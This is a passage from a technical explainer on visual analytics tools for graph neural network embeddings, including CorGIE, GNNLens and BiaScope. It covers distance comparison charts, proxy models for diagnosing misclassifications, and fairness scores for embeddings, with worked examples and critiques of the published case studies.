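The wait is around five seconds with about 1,000 nodes but can be two minutes with 10,000, which is a long time in a cycle that an analyst may want to repeat dozens of times.

UMAP takes most of the time. CorGIE works on all the boxes in parallel, so the wait depends on the size of the largest box, not the size of the graph. In the last two rows, the largest box grows by a factor of 1.5, while the UMAP time grows from 47 to 110 seconds, a factor of 2.3. This roughly fits work that grows with the square of the number of nodes, as it does when a program compares every pair of nodes in the box. If that continued, a box with 50,000 nodes would take almost two hours.

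### Latent neighbour blocks

The k-hop layout covers one or two groups. CorGIE has another view, called latent neighbour blocks, that shows whether graph neighbours are close together in latent space across the whole graph. It is modelled on maps of where journeys begin and end.

CorGIE divides the UMAP picture into a grid of 8 by 8 blocks. Inside each block it draws a miniature of the whole picture, also with 8 by 8 cells, and outlines the block's own cell in red. It shades each cell by how many graph neighbours of the block's nodes it contains. If the papers in one block have 150 neighbours, with 110 in the same block, 30 in adjacent blocks and ten elsewhere, the red-outlined cell is very dark, the cells around it are grey, and the rest are almost white. If the model had ignored the citations, the shading could be spread across the whole miniature.

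On Cora, the cells in and around the red outline were darker than the rest in every block. Liu and colleagues took this and the well-separated colours of the predicted topics as signs that the model had used the citations well to classify papers. The dark cells are weak evidence for that, because an untrained GNN, like the one that Kipf and Welling ran on the karate club, would probably produce them too. The separated topics are more informative, but accuracy already reflects that separation. The analyst could learn more from the blocks by comparing them with blocks drawn for the same network with random weights.

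The view also works badly for bipartite graphs, which have two kinds of nodes and edges only between the two kinds. In the film network, users link only to films, and the model places users and films in different parts of the latent space. A user's direct neighbours are therefore some distance away even if the model is excellent. Liu and colleagues found the view of little use for this network.

### The distance comparison chart

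The chart that compares distances is better for finding problem cases. Each point represents a pair of nodes, with their latent distance on the horizontal axis and their topological distance or, in a second tab, their feature distance on the vertical axis. A histogram along each axis shows how common each distance is. If the two spaces agree, the points rise from the lower left to the upper right.

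| | Small latent distance | Large latent distance |
|---|---|---|
| Large topological distance | The nodes share few neighbours, but the model groups them, perhaps because of their features | The nodes are unrelated and the model keeps them apart |
| Small topological distance | The nodes share neighbours and the model groups them | The nodes share neighbours, but the model separates them |

The pair from the earlier calculation, with a topological distance of 0.2 and a latent distance of 1, falls in the lower right. An analyst can brush that corner to highlight its pairs in every other view, then focus one of them.

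The analyst can also chart the pairs within a focal group separately from the pairs between two groups, which helps check the projection. If the latent distances between two groups are much larger than those within them, the groups are separate in the latent space and not just in the UMAP projection.

CorGIE takes a sample if there are more than a million node pairs. Cora's 2,708 papers make about 3.7 million pairs, so most of them can be missing from the chart, and a co-author network of 10,000 nodes makes about 50 million. A sample is fine for judging the overall pattern, but an empty corner doesn't prove that no suspicious pairs exist. Restricting the chart to pairs with an edge between them helps, since Cora has only about 5,400 of those.

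### Film recommendations with little support

Liu and colleagues tried the tool themselves on the film network, whose 5,000 edges connect users to the films they have watched. The model recommends a film by predicting a missing edge.

They first brushed two clusters of users in the latent space and focused them. In the k-hop layout, the users in one cluster were linked to every film in the next box, while those in the other were linked to only four. The model had evidently captured a real difference in what people watched.

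The users' features, on the other hand, looked useless. Each user has two, the number of votes and the average vote, and the feature distances were about as small between the clusters as within them. This is not quite conclusive, because Liu and colleagues also note that the two clusters' average votes had different distributions. They then retrained the model without the user features, and its loss and validation accuracy stayed about the same, which is much better evidence. The users' clusters in the latent space also became more scattered, and the two new groups that the researchers compared had no films in common.

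Liu and colleagues next looked at single recommendations. The model's first choice for user 5355 was *The Lord of the Rings: The Return of the King*. This user had watched two films, and neither had many viewers in common with the recommended one. One of them, *Suicide Squad*, had only five. The researchers considered the recommendation poor.

The paper contradicts itself about the distances between the user and the film. The text gives a topological distance of 0.05 and a latent distance of 0.97, but the caption of the matching figure gives 0.97 as the topological distance. The caption is almost certainly right. A topological distance of 0.05 would mean that the user and the film shared 95% of their neighbours, when the complaint is that they share so few. Liu and colleagues also report a topological distance of 0.72 for a recommendation they consider well supported and call it relatively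 small, which would be odd if the poor one had 0.05. And a latent distance of 0.05 makes sense for a model's top recommendation, since the model predicts edges from the embeddings. This pair therefore belongs in the upper left of the chart, because the user and the film are close together in the embeddings but share few neighbours in the graph.

The same film was a better recommendation for user 587, who had watched *Inception* and *The Dark Knight*, two films that share many viewers with it. But many of the other recommendations that Liu and colleagues checked made no sense to them, and they concluded that the training result was unsatisfactory. They suspected the problem came partly from the data, since most users had watched only one or two films.

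This is a reasonable diagnosis, but a recommendation with little support in the graph can still be good, because a recommender is meant to find links that aren't in the graph yet. User 5355 might love the film. Brumar, Appleby and colleagues (2023), in *RekomGNN*, a tool for examining the recommendations of GNNs, point out that this task has no ground truth beyond the graph. Nodes that share an edge should get a high probability, but it isn't clear that distant nodes should get a low one, because they may belong to the same community or have similar features.

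The model recommended the same film to both users, perhaps because it learned to recommend popular films to everyone. That would explain both the good case and the bad one. Counting how often each film appears among the users' top five would settle this quickly, without any display.

### A pair of papers and a class boundary

On Cora, Liu and colleagues looked for the model's mistakes. They brushed the lower right of the distance chart, where pairs of papers have similar neighbours but distant embeddings, and focused on one pair. The two papers had a topological distance of only 0.23, yet the k-hop layout showed that they had just one direct neighbour in common. That neighbour had many links, so the two papers shared most of the nodes two steps away.

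A single well-connected paper can make any two of its neighbours look close. Suppose the shared neighbour links to the two papers and to 76 others. Both papers can then reach the shared neighbour and those 76 within two steps, so they have 77 nodes in common. If another 23 nodes are within two steps of only one of the papers, the topological distance is 1 − 77/100 = 0.23.

A GCN treats such a paper quite differently because it scales messages by neighbour counts. If one of the two papers has three neighbours, the message from the well-connected neighbour they share gets a weight of 1/√(4 × 79) ≈ 0.06, while the paper's own vector gets 0.25. The shared neighbour then contributes little, and the two embeddings can easily differ. Pairs that share one well-connected neighbour will therefore tend to fill the suspicious corner of the chart, whether or not anything is wrong with them.

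One of the two papers in this case proved to be misclassified. Liu and colleagues think that the model separated the pair because their direct neighbours differ so much, and that it has trouble with such situations. But one pair is weak evidence. If a model classifies 81.5% of papers correctly, as Kipf and Welling's did on their test papers, about one random pair in three contains at least one misclassified paper. Showing that the corner is a good place to look for errors would require comparing the error rate there with the rate elsewhere.

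In the last case, a GNN researcher tried CorGIE on Cora in a study with five experts. He coloured the papers by whether the model had classified them correctly and saw that the errors were spread over several clusters. He then brushed a cluster in the middle of the latent-space plot, using a filter to select only the misclassified papers, and focused them.

Colouring the k-hop layout by predicted topic and then by true topic showed that the model had given the selected papers the same topic as their direct neighbours. That topic was correct for the neighbours, but the selected papers belonged to several others. The selected papers had few links to those neighbours, while the neighbours had many links to the papers one step further out. The expert, who had used Cora for years but had never looked at these papers, concluded that the errors lay at a boundary between classes.

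He then checked the distance chart and found that the feature distances among the selected papers were large compared with those in the whole graph. He guessed that more training wouldn't fix these errors, but that a model making better use of the words might.

This is the most convincing of the three cases because the expert combined the labels, citations and words into an explanation that a developer could act on. But he didn't test it. The selection also contained only errors, so he couldn't see whether the correctly classified papers in the same cluster had equally few links. If they did, sparse links wouldn't explain much about the errors. He could have checked this quickly by focusing the correct papers as a second group.

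### Graphs that are too large to draw

CorGIE suits graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes, but real graphs are often much larger. Brumar and colleagues worked with engineers building a recommender for data analysts. The engineers' graph of databases, workbooks, users and other items had 211,515 nodes and 459,150 edges.

RekomGNN doesn't draw this graph, mainly because Brumar and colleagues found no evidence that a drawing helped the engineers judge recommendations. The graph's size was a secondary reason. To see how far apart two nodes are in a drawing, a person has to count the steps by eye, which a program can do instead. RekomGNN therefore turns the graph into columns of a table, such as the length of the shortest path, the community a node belongs to, and its centrality (a measure of how well placed it is in the network).

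The engineer picks a node, such as a user, and sees a sample of the items the model might recommend to it, drawn from the whole range of predicted probabilities. A scatterplot shows these probabilities against any column the engineer drags onto the axis. In one plot, the model gave other users lower probabilities than databases or workbooks, whichever community they came from.

The views are still linked, but the actions work differently from CorGIE's. Hovering over an item enlarges it in the other plots, and brushing a range of probabilities removes items outside that range from them. Brumar and colleagues kept the table fixed because they found it disorienting when it changed in response to the plots.

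A table of computed node properties scales well, and it is clearly better than a drawing for a question like "how far apart are these two nodes?" But it limits the engineer to properties that someone has thought to compute. The expert who used CorGIE on Cora noticed that the misclassified papers had few links to well-connected neighbours. A table could show this too, but only after someone thought to add a column for it. For a large graph, a sensible compromise may be to find interesting nodes with a table and then draw the few hundred nodes around them.

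### When a mismatch is not a fault

The method depends on the assumption that a good model should place nodes close together if they are close in the graph or have similar features. This is often true, but there are important exceptions.

In the earlier chain of four papers, B–A–C–D, A and B are about rewards and C and D are about mutations. B and D can each reach A and C within two steps, so if a paper doesn't count as its own neighbour, they have identical neighbours and a topological distance of 0. Their embeddings after one layer were (0.91, 0) and (0, 0.91), which gives a latent distance of 1. A second layer with the same weights would bring the embeddings somewhat closer together, but they would still be far apart. Separating them is correct because the two papers are about different topics, even though the pair looks about as suspicious as possible on the distance chart.

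The opposite corner has the same problem. In the final embedding, a perfect classifier would give every Cora paper on genetic algorithms nearly the same seven probabilities. Two of these papers with no common neighbours would have a latent distance of about 0 and a topological distance of 1, so even a perfect classifier would produce many mismatches.

Liu and colleagues, a different group, describe how a chemist used their tool, LatentFlow, to study a GNN that predicts how well small molecules dissolve in water. LatentFlow links a plot of the molecules' embeddings to drawings of the molecules, and the chemist can colour the plot by any label. The chemist began by dividing the molecules into aryl molecules, which contain aromatic rings such as benzene, and alkyl molecules, which are mostly chains.

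At the start of training, the two types occupied separate regions of the latent space, but by the end they were completely mixed. When the chemist coloured the same points by solubility, the early plots showed no clear order, while the last one ran smoothly from soluble molecules on one side to insoluble ones on the other. The model had replaced a grouping by structure with one that suited its task, although the mixing of the two types alone would have made it look worse. Inspecting individual molecules suggested that the model now relied on properties such as size and the presence of chlorine.

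An analyst should first decide which kind of correspondence the task requires. For link prediction, the neighbours in the graph matter a lot. For classification or predicting solubility, the label is the better comparison, and a mismatch with the graph mainly suggests where to look.

Even then, someone has to decide how much agreement is enough. Liu and colleagues leave this to the viewer, describing the match between spaces as a qualitative judgement that can't be computed exactly. That seems too modest, since CorGIE already has the distances. An analyst could calculate the correlation between latent and topological distance over all pairs of nodes, for both the trained network and an untrained copy. If the correlation were 0.6 for the trained network and 0.58 for the untrained one, hardly any of the agreement would be due to training, even if the charts appeared to match well.

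## Tracing misclassified and unfairly embedded nodes

Many of the odd-looking node pairs that analysts find with CorGIE's distance chart turn out to be harmless. If the data include true labels, an analyst can instead start from the misclassified nodes and look for what they have in common. Jin and colleagues built GNNLens for this purpose (preprint 2020, published 2022). They worked for four months with two GNN experts, who also co-authored the paper and carried out both case studies below.

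The experts blamed most wrong predictions either on mistakes in the training data, such as wrong labels, or on message passing that mixes misleading information from a node's neighbours into its embedding. GNNLens is meant to help an analyst tell which of these caused an error.

### Two proxy models

A GNN combines edges and features, so its prediction alone doesn't show which was responsible. GNNLens therefore compares the GNN with two proxy models, each trained with the same settings on only part of the input.

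The features-only model is an ordinary neural network that uses each node's own features and no edges. Kipf and Welling's words-only network for Cora is an example.

The structure-only model is a GNN that uses the graph's edges but no node features. A GNN needs some input for each node, so each node gets a row of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that node. For three nodes, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These rows identify the nodes without describing them, so the model can learn only from how the nodes are connected.

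When the GNN gets a node wrong, the analyst checks which proxy models made the same wrong prediction.

| Same wrong prediction from | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| The structure-only model | The error comes from the node's position in the graph |
| The features-only model | The error comes from the node's own features |
| Both | The edges and the features point to the same other class, so the label may be wrong |
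| Neither | The error comes from the combination, perhaps from the neighbours' features |

The last row matters because neither proxy model uses the features of a node's neighbours, which make up most of a GNN's input. A GNN could misclassify a theory paper only because it cites five papers full of the word "reward", and both proxies could fail to reveal this.

Agreement is also only a correlation, since the proxies are separate models with their own weights and can reach the same answer as the GNN for a different reason. The structure-only model is particularly unreliable far from the training nodes. With two layers, training adjusts a node's own input weights only if the node is within two steps of a training node, and each prediction uses nodes up to two steps away. If a node is five or more steps from every training node, its structure-only prediction therefore uses input weights that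 training never fitted to any label.

### Measuring a node's surroundings

GNNLens also calculates several measures for each node, most of which compare its label with the labels around it.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Degree | The number of neighbours |
| Label consistency | The share of neighbours that have the same true label as the node |
| Distance to training nodes | The number of steps to the nearest training node |
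| Nearest training labels | The mix of labels among the training nodes at that distance, and whether the most common one matches the node's true label |
| Most similar training labels | The same for the five training nodes whose features are most similar, by cosine similarity |

Label consistency has three variants, which replace the true label of the node, of its neighbours, or of both with the GNN's prediction. Suppose a theory paper has four neighbours, one about theory and three about neural networks, and the GNN predicts neural networks for all five papers. The label consistency is 1/4, because one neighbour shares the paper's true topic. Using the neighbours' predicted topics instead gives 0, because none of them is predicted to be about theory. Using the predicted topic only for the paper itself gives 3/4, and using predicted topics for all five papers gives 1. One would expect these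 numbers if the neighbours had influenced the paper's prediction more than its own words did.

A consistency of 0 can mean either that a node has no neighbours or that its neighbours all have other labels, which are quite different problems. If two labels tie for the most common among the nearest training nodes, GNNLens records the match as "not sure". Nearly all the measures rely on the recorded labels being correct, which becomes important in the second case study.

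### From hundreds of errors to one node

The analyst begins with the parallel sets view, a chart with one horizontal axis per measure. Each axis is divided into segments, such as "correct" and "wrong", whose widths show how many nodes they contain. Ribbons join the segments of neighbouring axes. A wide ribbon from "wrong" to "class 7" means many errors are in class 7, and clicking it selects those nodes. Measures such as distance must first be divided into ranges. Jin and colleagues recommend using fewer than five axes at a time.

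The selected nodes then appear in the projection view as glyphs, small symbols that each show several measures. The view has four planes, which cover the three models' predictions, the neighbours' labels, the nearest training nodes and the most similar training nodes. In the first plane, each glyph has the true label in the centre, surrounded by a pie chart of the three predictions and a ring for the GNN's confidence. If the analyst circles glyphs in one plane, lines connect them to the same nodes in the others.

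To place the glyphs, GNNLens defines a distance for each plane and projects the nodes with t-SNE or UMAP. For nodes $a$ and $b$ in the first plane, the distance is

$$D_1^2(a,b) = [y_a \neq y_b] + \sum_{m=1}^{3} [p_{a,m} \neq p_{b,m}] + (c_a - c_b)^2$$

$y$ is the true label, $p_{a,m}$ is model $m$'s prediction for node $a$, and $c$ is the GNN's confidence. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

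For example, suppose two papers are both labelled "neural networks". The GNN and the features-only model predict "probabilistic methods" for both. The structure-only model predicts "neural networks" for the first paper and "probabilistic methods" for the second. The GNN's confidence is 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The labels and the other two models' predictions match, so they add nothing to the squared distance. The differing structure-only predictions add 1 and the difference in confidence adds 0.3² = 0.09, so $D_1^2 = 1.09$ and the distance is about 1.04. If the structure-only predictions had matched, the distance would be 0.3.

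The view has room for fewer than 300 glyphs, so GNNLens merges nodes into clusters in which no two members are more than 0.5 apart. Any difference in a label or prediction makes the distance at least 1, so each cluster in this plane contains only nodes with the same true label and the same three predictions. Counting these combinations in a spreadsheet would give nearly the same groups, but the plane's links to the other three planes are harder to reproduce there. The positions of the clusters mean little, because the program also pushes overlapping glyphs apart after the projection.

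From there the analyst picks a single node and finds it in the graph view, which can show only the node's one-hop and two-hop neighbours. The feature matrix lists the node's features next to those of the most similar training nodes. Features that occur mostly in nodes with the same predicted class come first, because they may explain the prediction.

Newer tools also let developers go from statistics to individual items. GNN-VIEW, by Lucatelli and colleagues, has an "Inspect" mode, where a developer selects parts of the graph by their statistics and sees them on a map. A separate "Explain" mode measures how the trained model uses the graph's connections. GNN-VIEW is for models that forecast the weather and the ocean, whereas GNNLens handles only node classification.

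### Why one class of products failed

The first expert used GNNLens on Amazon Photo, a network of 7,650 camera products in eight classes. An edge joins two products that the same customers buy, and the features are words from the reviews. A GCN classified 91.15% of the products correctly and misclassified the other 677.

The parallel sets view showed that class 7 had the highest error rate. The expert later selected 150 misclassified products from this class, which has only 331 products. Class 7 contains about 4% of the products but at least 22% of the errors.

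His first idea was that the model had too few training examples, since class 7 is small. But class 0 is about as small, with 369 products and similarly few training examples, and the GCN classified most of it correctly. This comparison involves only two classes, but it made him doubt that size alone explained the errors.

He then looked at the training nodes nearest each product. The most common label among them was correct for 355 of the 369 products in class 0 (96%), but wrong for 264 of the 331 in class 7 (80%). Most products in both classes were within two steps of a training node, close enough for it to affect a two-layer GCN's prediction. He suspected that class 7 did badly because its products were surrounded by training examples from other classes.

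The difference between the classes is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the surroundings caused the errors. If the 150 selected products are all the errors in class 7, the GCN classified the other 181 correctly. Only 67 products in the class lacked a mismatch with the nearest training label, so the GCN classified at least 114 products correctly despite a mismatch. The expert could have compared the error rates of class 7 products with and without a mismatch in two clicks in the parallel sets view, but Jin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

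The other planes fitted his suspicion. Most of the 150 products had neighbours with other labels, and their most similar training nodes rarely came from class 7. He examined one of three products that the GCN had misclassified even though their labels were in its training data. Most of this product's neighbours belonged to other classes, and the structure-only model made the same mistake. The product's words also closely resembled those of products from other classes.

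However, the features-only model had classified this product correctly, so the product's words must have contained something useful. The expert wondered whether the model had simply memorised the training products. He checked class 7 and found that the model had classified every training product correctly and every test product incorrectly. This is the best test in the case study, because the result could easily have contradicted his suspicion. It also shows that analysts should compare the proxy models on test nodes, since a proxy can classify a training node correctly without having learned anything general.

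Jin and colleagues also ran GNNExplainer on one product. The part of the graph it picked out contained products from other classes, which they took as support for the expert's account. This is weak support, because if most of the product's neighbours belong to other classes, almost any selection of them would include some from those classes.

The expert proposed giving errors on class 7 more weight during training, but he didn't try it. With a weight of five, one misclassified product from class 7 would count as much as five from another class. This could help, but it could also make the GCN assign other products to class 7 by mistake, so a developer would have to retrain the model and count the errors in all eight classes. The idea that neighbours misled the GCN also remains a conjecture. Testing it directly would require removing edges, which GNNLens doesn't support, though Jin and colleagues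 planned a related feature for adding nodes and edges.

### When the label is wrong

The second expert studied Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers with the same seven topics as Cora. A graph attention network misclassified about 389 of the papers, for an accuracy of 86.16% overall and 84.70% on the test papers.

He wanted to find errors caused by the papers' words, not their citations. In the parallel sets view, he selected papers that met three conditions: the GNN was wrong, the nearest training papers mostly had the paper's recorded topic, and the training papers with the most similar words mostly had another topic. In the projection view, the GNN's predictions for these papers usually matched the main topic of the training papers with similar words. In the cluster he chose, the features-only model also agreed with the GNN.

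One paper in this cluster was labeled "neural networks", but all the evidence from its words suggested probabilistic methods. The feature matrix listed "markov", "model" and "chain" first, and the paper's title was "Equivalence of Linear Boltzmann Chains and Hidden Markov Models". After checking the content, the expert decided that the model was right and the label was wrong.

Three of the paper's neighbours had the same label, and all three models classified them as probabilistic methods. These neighbours were all titled "Gibbs-Markov Models", and the expert considered them mislabelled too.

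The expert's conclusion is plausible, and GNNLens helped him reach it quickly. But it covers only four of about 389 errors, and the three neighbours with the same title are probably duplicate records of one paper. The expert was also the only judge. A Boltzmann chain is closely related to the Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, so someone could reasonably have chosen the first paper's original label, and the paper may belong to both topics.

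The mistaken labels also affected the measures that led him there. The three neighbours shared the paper's recorded topic, which raised its label consistency and made the label look well supported by the graph. Neighbouring wrong labels make each other look right, so an analyst who trusts the graph measures could easily draw the opposite conclusion, which he avoided by reading the titles.

It is less clear that the words caused the prediction. Jin and colleagues also analysed one of the papers with Integrated Gradients, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Much of the credit went to neighbouring papers on probabilistic methods, so the citations may have contributed as much as the words, even though the features-only model gave the same answer.

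The expert recommended checking every paper that has these three words and the label "neural networks". A short script could find them. But if a developer corrects only labels that the model disagrees with, its measured accuracy can only go up, because wrong labels that it happens to agree with stay in the data. A fair correction would also review a random sample of the apparently correct papers. (There are automatic methods for finding label errors, but they leave the same decision to a person.)

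*Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification* (2025) automates part of the search for difficult nodes. Its method looks for pairs of nodes with similar features and surroundings that a GNN puts in different classes. On Cora and on PubMed, a larger citation network, a GCN's accuracy was much lower among the top-ranked nodes than among all test nodes, and it rose toward the overall accuracy as the list grew longer. A comparison like this was missing for the suspicious corner of CorGIE's chart. The lower accuracy shows that similar nodes with different predictions are a good place to look for errors, although a person still has to work out what went wrong.

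### Scoring unfairness in an embedding

A model can also be unfair to people without misclassifying anyone. If a social network recommends friends by comparing embeddings, some users may get poor recommendations because of where the model placed them. *BiaScope* (Rissaki, Scarone and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive tool for finding such users. It supports several kinds of embedding methods, only one of which is a GNN.

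BiaScope has two scores, based on different ideas of fairness. Individual fairness means treating similar individuals similarly, and BiaScope counts nodes as similar if they are close together in the graph. The individual score of node $i$ is the sum of its squared distances to its k-hop neighbours $N_k(i)$ in the latent space:

$$\text{score}(i,k) = \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

A higher score means that the node is farther from its neighbours and is therefore, by this definition, treated less fairly.

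Suppose a graph has the edges A–B, A–C and C–D, and the embeddings are A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (0, 4) and D (8, 0). A's direct neighbours are B and C, at squared distances of 1 and 16, so its one-hop score is 17. The two-hop score also includes D, at a squared distance of 64, which brings the total to 81.

Nodes with many neighbours naturally have larger sums, so BiaScope divides each score by the number of direct neighbours. It then divides the results by the largest one, so that the worst node gets a score of 1:

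| Node | Score for one hop | Direct neighbours | Score per neighbour | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 2 | 8.5 | 0.11 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C | 96 | 2 | 48 | 0.60 |
| D | 80 | 1 | 80 | 1.00 |

For two or more hops, the sum covers the larger neighbourhood but is still divided by the number of direct neighbours. A user whose only friend has 100 friends then gets the sum of 100 squared distances divided by one, and can look extremely unfairly treated just because that friend is popular.

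The final scores are also hard to compare between embeddings. BiaScope draws the same network twice, side by side, and shades nodes darker the higher their scores under each embedding. Rissaki and colleagues used this view to compare two embeddings of a Facebook network of about 4,000 users, one from Node2Vec, a method based on random walks, and one from a GNN called HGCN. The Node2Vec picture was lighter overall, and they concluded that its embeddings were fairer.

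If the colours show the final scores, this doesn't follow. One embedding might give every node a score of 10 per neighbour, except for a single node with 1,000. After the division, almost every node gets 0.01 and the picture is nearly white. If another embedding gives every node a score of 1, they all stay at 1 after the division and the picture is completely dark, even though every node is closer to its neighbours than in the first embedding. The undivided scores aren't directly comparable either, because doubling all the coordinates of an embedding multiplies its scores by four without changing which nodes are closest to which. Comparing two embeddings would need a common scale, such as the average squared distance between random pairs of nodes.

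Comparisons within one embedding are safer. In the HGCN picture, the dark nodes were concentrated in a few communities, which an average over the whole network would have hidden. (A table with the average score of each community would show this too.)

The individual score has a more basic problem. An embedding that puts every node at the same point counts as perfectly fair, because all the distances are zero, but it is useless because nobody can tell the users apart. Less extreme versions may be common in GNNs, since adding layers can lower the scores just by blurring the differences between neighbouring nodes. The score therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of how well the embedding performs on its task.

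### From a high score to its cause

BiaScope's "Diagnose" view lists all the nodes in a table that the analyst can sort by score. When the analyst picks a node, the tool draws its neighbourhood in the graph next to a PCA projection of the same nodes' embeddings. The two views are linked, and colours show how many steps each node is from the chosen node. Rissaki and colleagues added a small plot of the entire embedding to show scale, after experts who tried the tool couldn't tell whether the distances were large.

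One user in the Facebook network had a high score under Node2Vec. This user belonged to two groups of friends in the graph, and the two groups were far apart in the PCA projection. PCA can't exaggerate distances, so the groups were also far apart in the embedding. This suggests that users who link two communities may be embedded unfairly.

The explanation makes sense, because such a user can't be close to both groups. Suppose the groups are 10 units apart and the user has equally many friends in each. The user's average squared distance to friends is lowest halfway between the groups, where it is 5² = 25. Inside one of the groups, half the friends would be at a squared distance of about 0 and half at about 100, for an average of about 50. A user whose friends are all in one group can have an average close to 0.

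This also means the score can be high without any fault in the method. Lowering it much would require moving the two communities closer together, which could make the embedding worse for everyone else. The harm to the user depends on the recommendations. Someone halfway between two groups may get good suggestions from both, or suggestions from people in neither. Rissaki and colleagues showed one such user and didn't check whether linking communities explains high scores across the network. Correlating the scores with betweenness centrality, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between others, could test this.

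### Who gets recommended

BiaScope's group score concerns recommendations. For each user, it finds the $k$ other users with the largest dot products who aren't yet friends with that user. It then compares the share of each group among them with an equal split:

$$\text{group score}(i,k,z) = \frac{1}{|Z|} - \text{share}(i,k,z)$$

Here $z$ is a group, such as one gender, and $|Z|$ is the number of groups. If eight of ten recommendations have gender 0 and two have gender 1, the scores are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for gender 0 and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for gender 1. A score of 0 means equal representation. With two groups and an odd number of recommendations, the score cannot be 0.

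In another example from the Facebook network, Rissaki and colleagues found a user whose recommendations were mostly people of the same gender. They point out that a recommender based on these embeddings would reinforce the tendency of similar people to befriend each other.

One user's recommendations are weak evidence of this, because some lists are lopsided by chance. If both genders were equally common and the ten recommendations were random, about 11% of users would still get at least eight recommendations of the same gender. In a network of 4,039 users, that is about 440 people, and sorting the table by score would put them at the top. A better test would be the average score over all users, calculated separately for each gender and compared with the average that random recommendations would produce. If only 37% of the users have gender 1, random recommendations would give that group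 an average score of 0.13, even though the embedding did not cause it.

If an embedding puts every node at the same point, all the dot products are equal, so the recommendations depend on how the program breaks ties. Rissaki and colleagues suggest choosing the smallest node number. Nearly everyone would then be recommended the same few users, and the group score would depend on who comes first in the file.

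Individual and group fairness can also conflict. *FairRankVis* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares both in models that rank the nodes of a graph. In one example, a model designed to be fair to individuals ranked users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and an analyst compared the top 50 by gender and number of fans. The correction for individuals may have introduced a preference for a group, so analysts have good reason to check both scores.

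### How embeddings distort small groups

Tools such as BiaScope can show which nodes or groups have high scores, but they don't explain why an ordinary training method would treat groups differently. *Information Loss and Disparate Effects in Network Embeddings* (Chuang and Chaintreau, 2026; first released in 2025) explains this mathematically for a simple kind of embedding. The embedding learns only from the links, without node features, and predicts the probability of a link by applying the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ to the dot product of the two nodes' vectors.

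They study random graphs with two communities. Two nodes are linked with probability $p$ if both are in the first community, $r$ if both are in the second, and $q$ if they are in different ones. With enough data, all nodes in a community get essentially the same dot products.

The dot product of a vector with itself is never negative, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so if all the nodes in a community have the same vector, the predicted probability of a link between any two of them is at least 50%. Real communities are usually much sparser than that, so the predictions are too high.

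They needn't be too high by the same amount, however. One of Chuang and Chaintreau's examples has two separate communities with 70% and 30% of the nodes. Within each community, 10% of the pairs have links. Solving their equations for this example gives the following predictions:

| Pair of nodes | True share of links | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the larger community | 10% | 52% |
| Both in the smaller community | 10% | 59% |
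| One in each | 0% | 46% |

The larger community has more than five times as many pairs, since (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4. Errors there add more to the training loss, so training reduces them even when this increases errors in the smaller community. A recommender that ranks pairs by these predictions would put every pair in the smaller community ahead of every pair in the larger one, even though all the pairs are equally likely to be friends. Training makes a similar trade-off when one community is sparser than the other.

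How much information survives depends on the link probabilities and not on the sizes of the communities. There are three possibilities:

- If both communities are dense, with $p$ and $r$ above 0.5, and the links between them meet a further condition, the embedding preserves all three probabilities.
- If both are sparse and there are enough links between them, so that $(0.5 - q)^2 \leq (0.5 - p)(0.5 - r)$, every node gets the zero vector. With $p = r = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$, for example, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.16.
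- Otherwise, the embedding shows which nodes belong together, but very different graphs can have the same embedding. Most real networks are in this category.

In the second case, training produces the embedding with all nodes at one point. BiaScope's individual score would be zero for every node, and the embedding would contain no information about the graph.

The third case matters more for people who look at embeddings. In an example with three equally sized communities, 20%, 30% and 40% of the node pairs inside them are linked, and there are no links between communities. The same embedding fits a graph where these shares are about 66%, 70% and 72%, and where 36% to 43% of the pairs from different communities are also linked. An analyst cannot tell from the embedding alone which graph it came from. Seeing the graph would make this clear immediately, which is a good reason to show the two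 side by side.

The effect can also make BiaScope's scores misleading. Training squeezes small and sparse communities into a smaller part of the latent space, so their members are close to their neighbours and tend to get low individual scores. The tool would then rate them as fairly treated, even though link predictions are worse for them than for the majority.

Chuang and Chaintreau tested their theory on Facebook networks from 100 American universities in 2005. They selected students graduating in 2005 and 2008, embedded each network in six dimensions and measured how much the predicted share of links in each group exceeded the true share. The embedding consistently exaggerated links more in smaller and sparser groups. The differences between networks also correlated strongly with the theory's predictions, which used only three numbers per network: the share of linked pairs within each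 class and between the two.

This is much stronger evidence than a single example from a display, but the theory doesn't cover GNNs, which use node features and are often trained for a different task. Chuang and Chaintreau regard the limits of GNNs as a separate matter. They also point out that predicting too many links for a minority isn't always harmful. It makes the predictions less accurate for that group, but it could also make its members more visible in the network.

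### From a biased model to its training data

Message passing can bias a GNN by sharpening the differences between groups' embeddings when people mostly befriend others in their own group. The features-only model from GNNLens would be useful for checking this. If two groups' error rates differ by 3 percentage points for that model and 8 for the GNN, the edges are probably responsible for much of the GNN's gap. The analyst should repeat the comparison over several training runs, since small groups' error rates can vary a lot between runs.

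GNNFairViz, a later tool than BiaScope, approaches the problem from the data. Its developers describe it on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, as a way to study how selected nodes affect a GNN's bias. It gives clues about which nodes to select and lets the user choose between different views of fairness. BiaScope also links its scores to the graph, but its user starts from one node's score and looks for the cause in that node's surroundings.

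A program can also do this search by itself. *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution* (2022) introduced a method that estimates how much each training node contributes to the difference in how a GNN treats two groups. A developer can use the estimates to decide which nodes to keep in the training set. The method covers every training node, whereas a person using GNNFairViz can try only a limited number of selections. But the estimates don't show what the most harmful nodes have in common, and a developer who deletes those nodes without examining them may remove the few members of a minority that the model could have learned from.

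## Comparing embeddings across layers, epochs and models

The tools so far mostly show one finished embedding at a time. But a GNN produces an embedding at every layer, and each training epoch (one pass through the training data) changes all of them. Developers also train several versions of a model and want to know how they differ beyond their test scores.

### What two embeddings have in common

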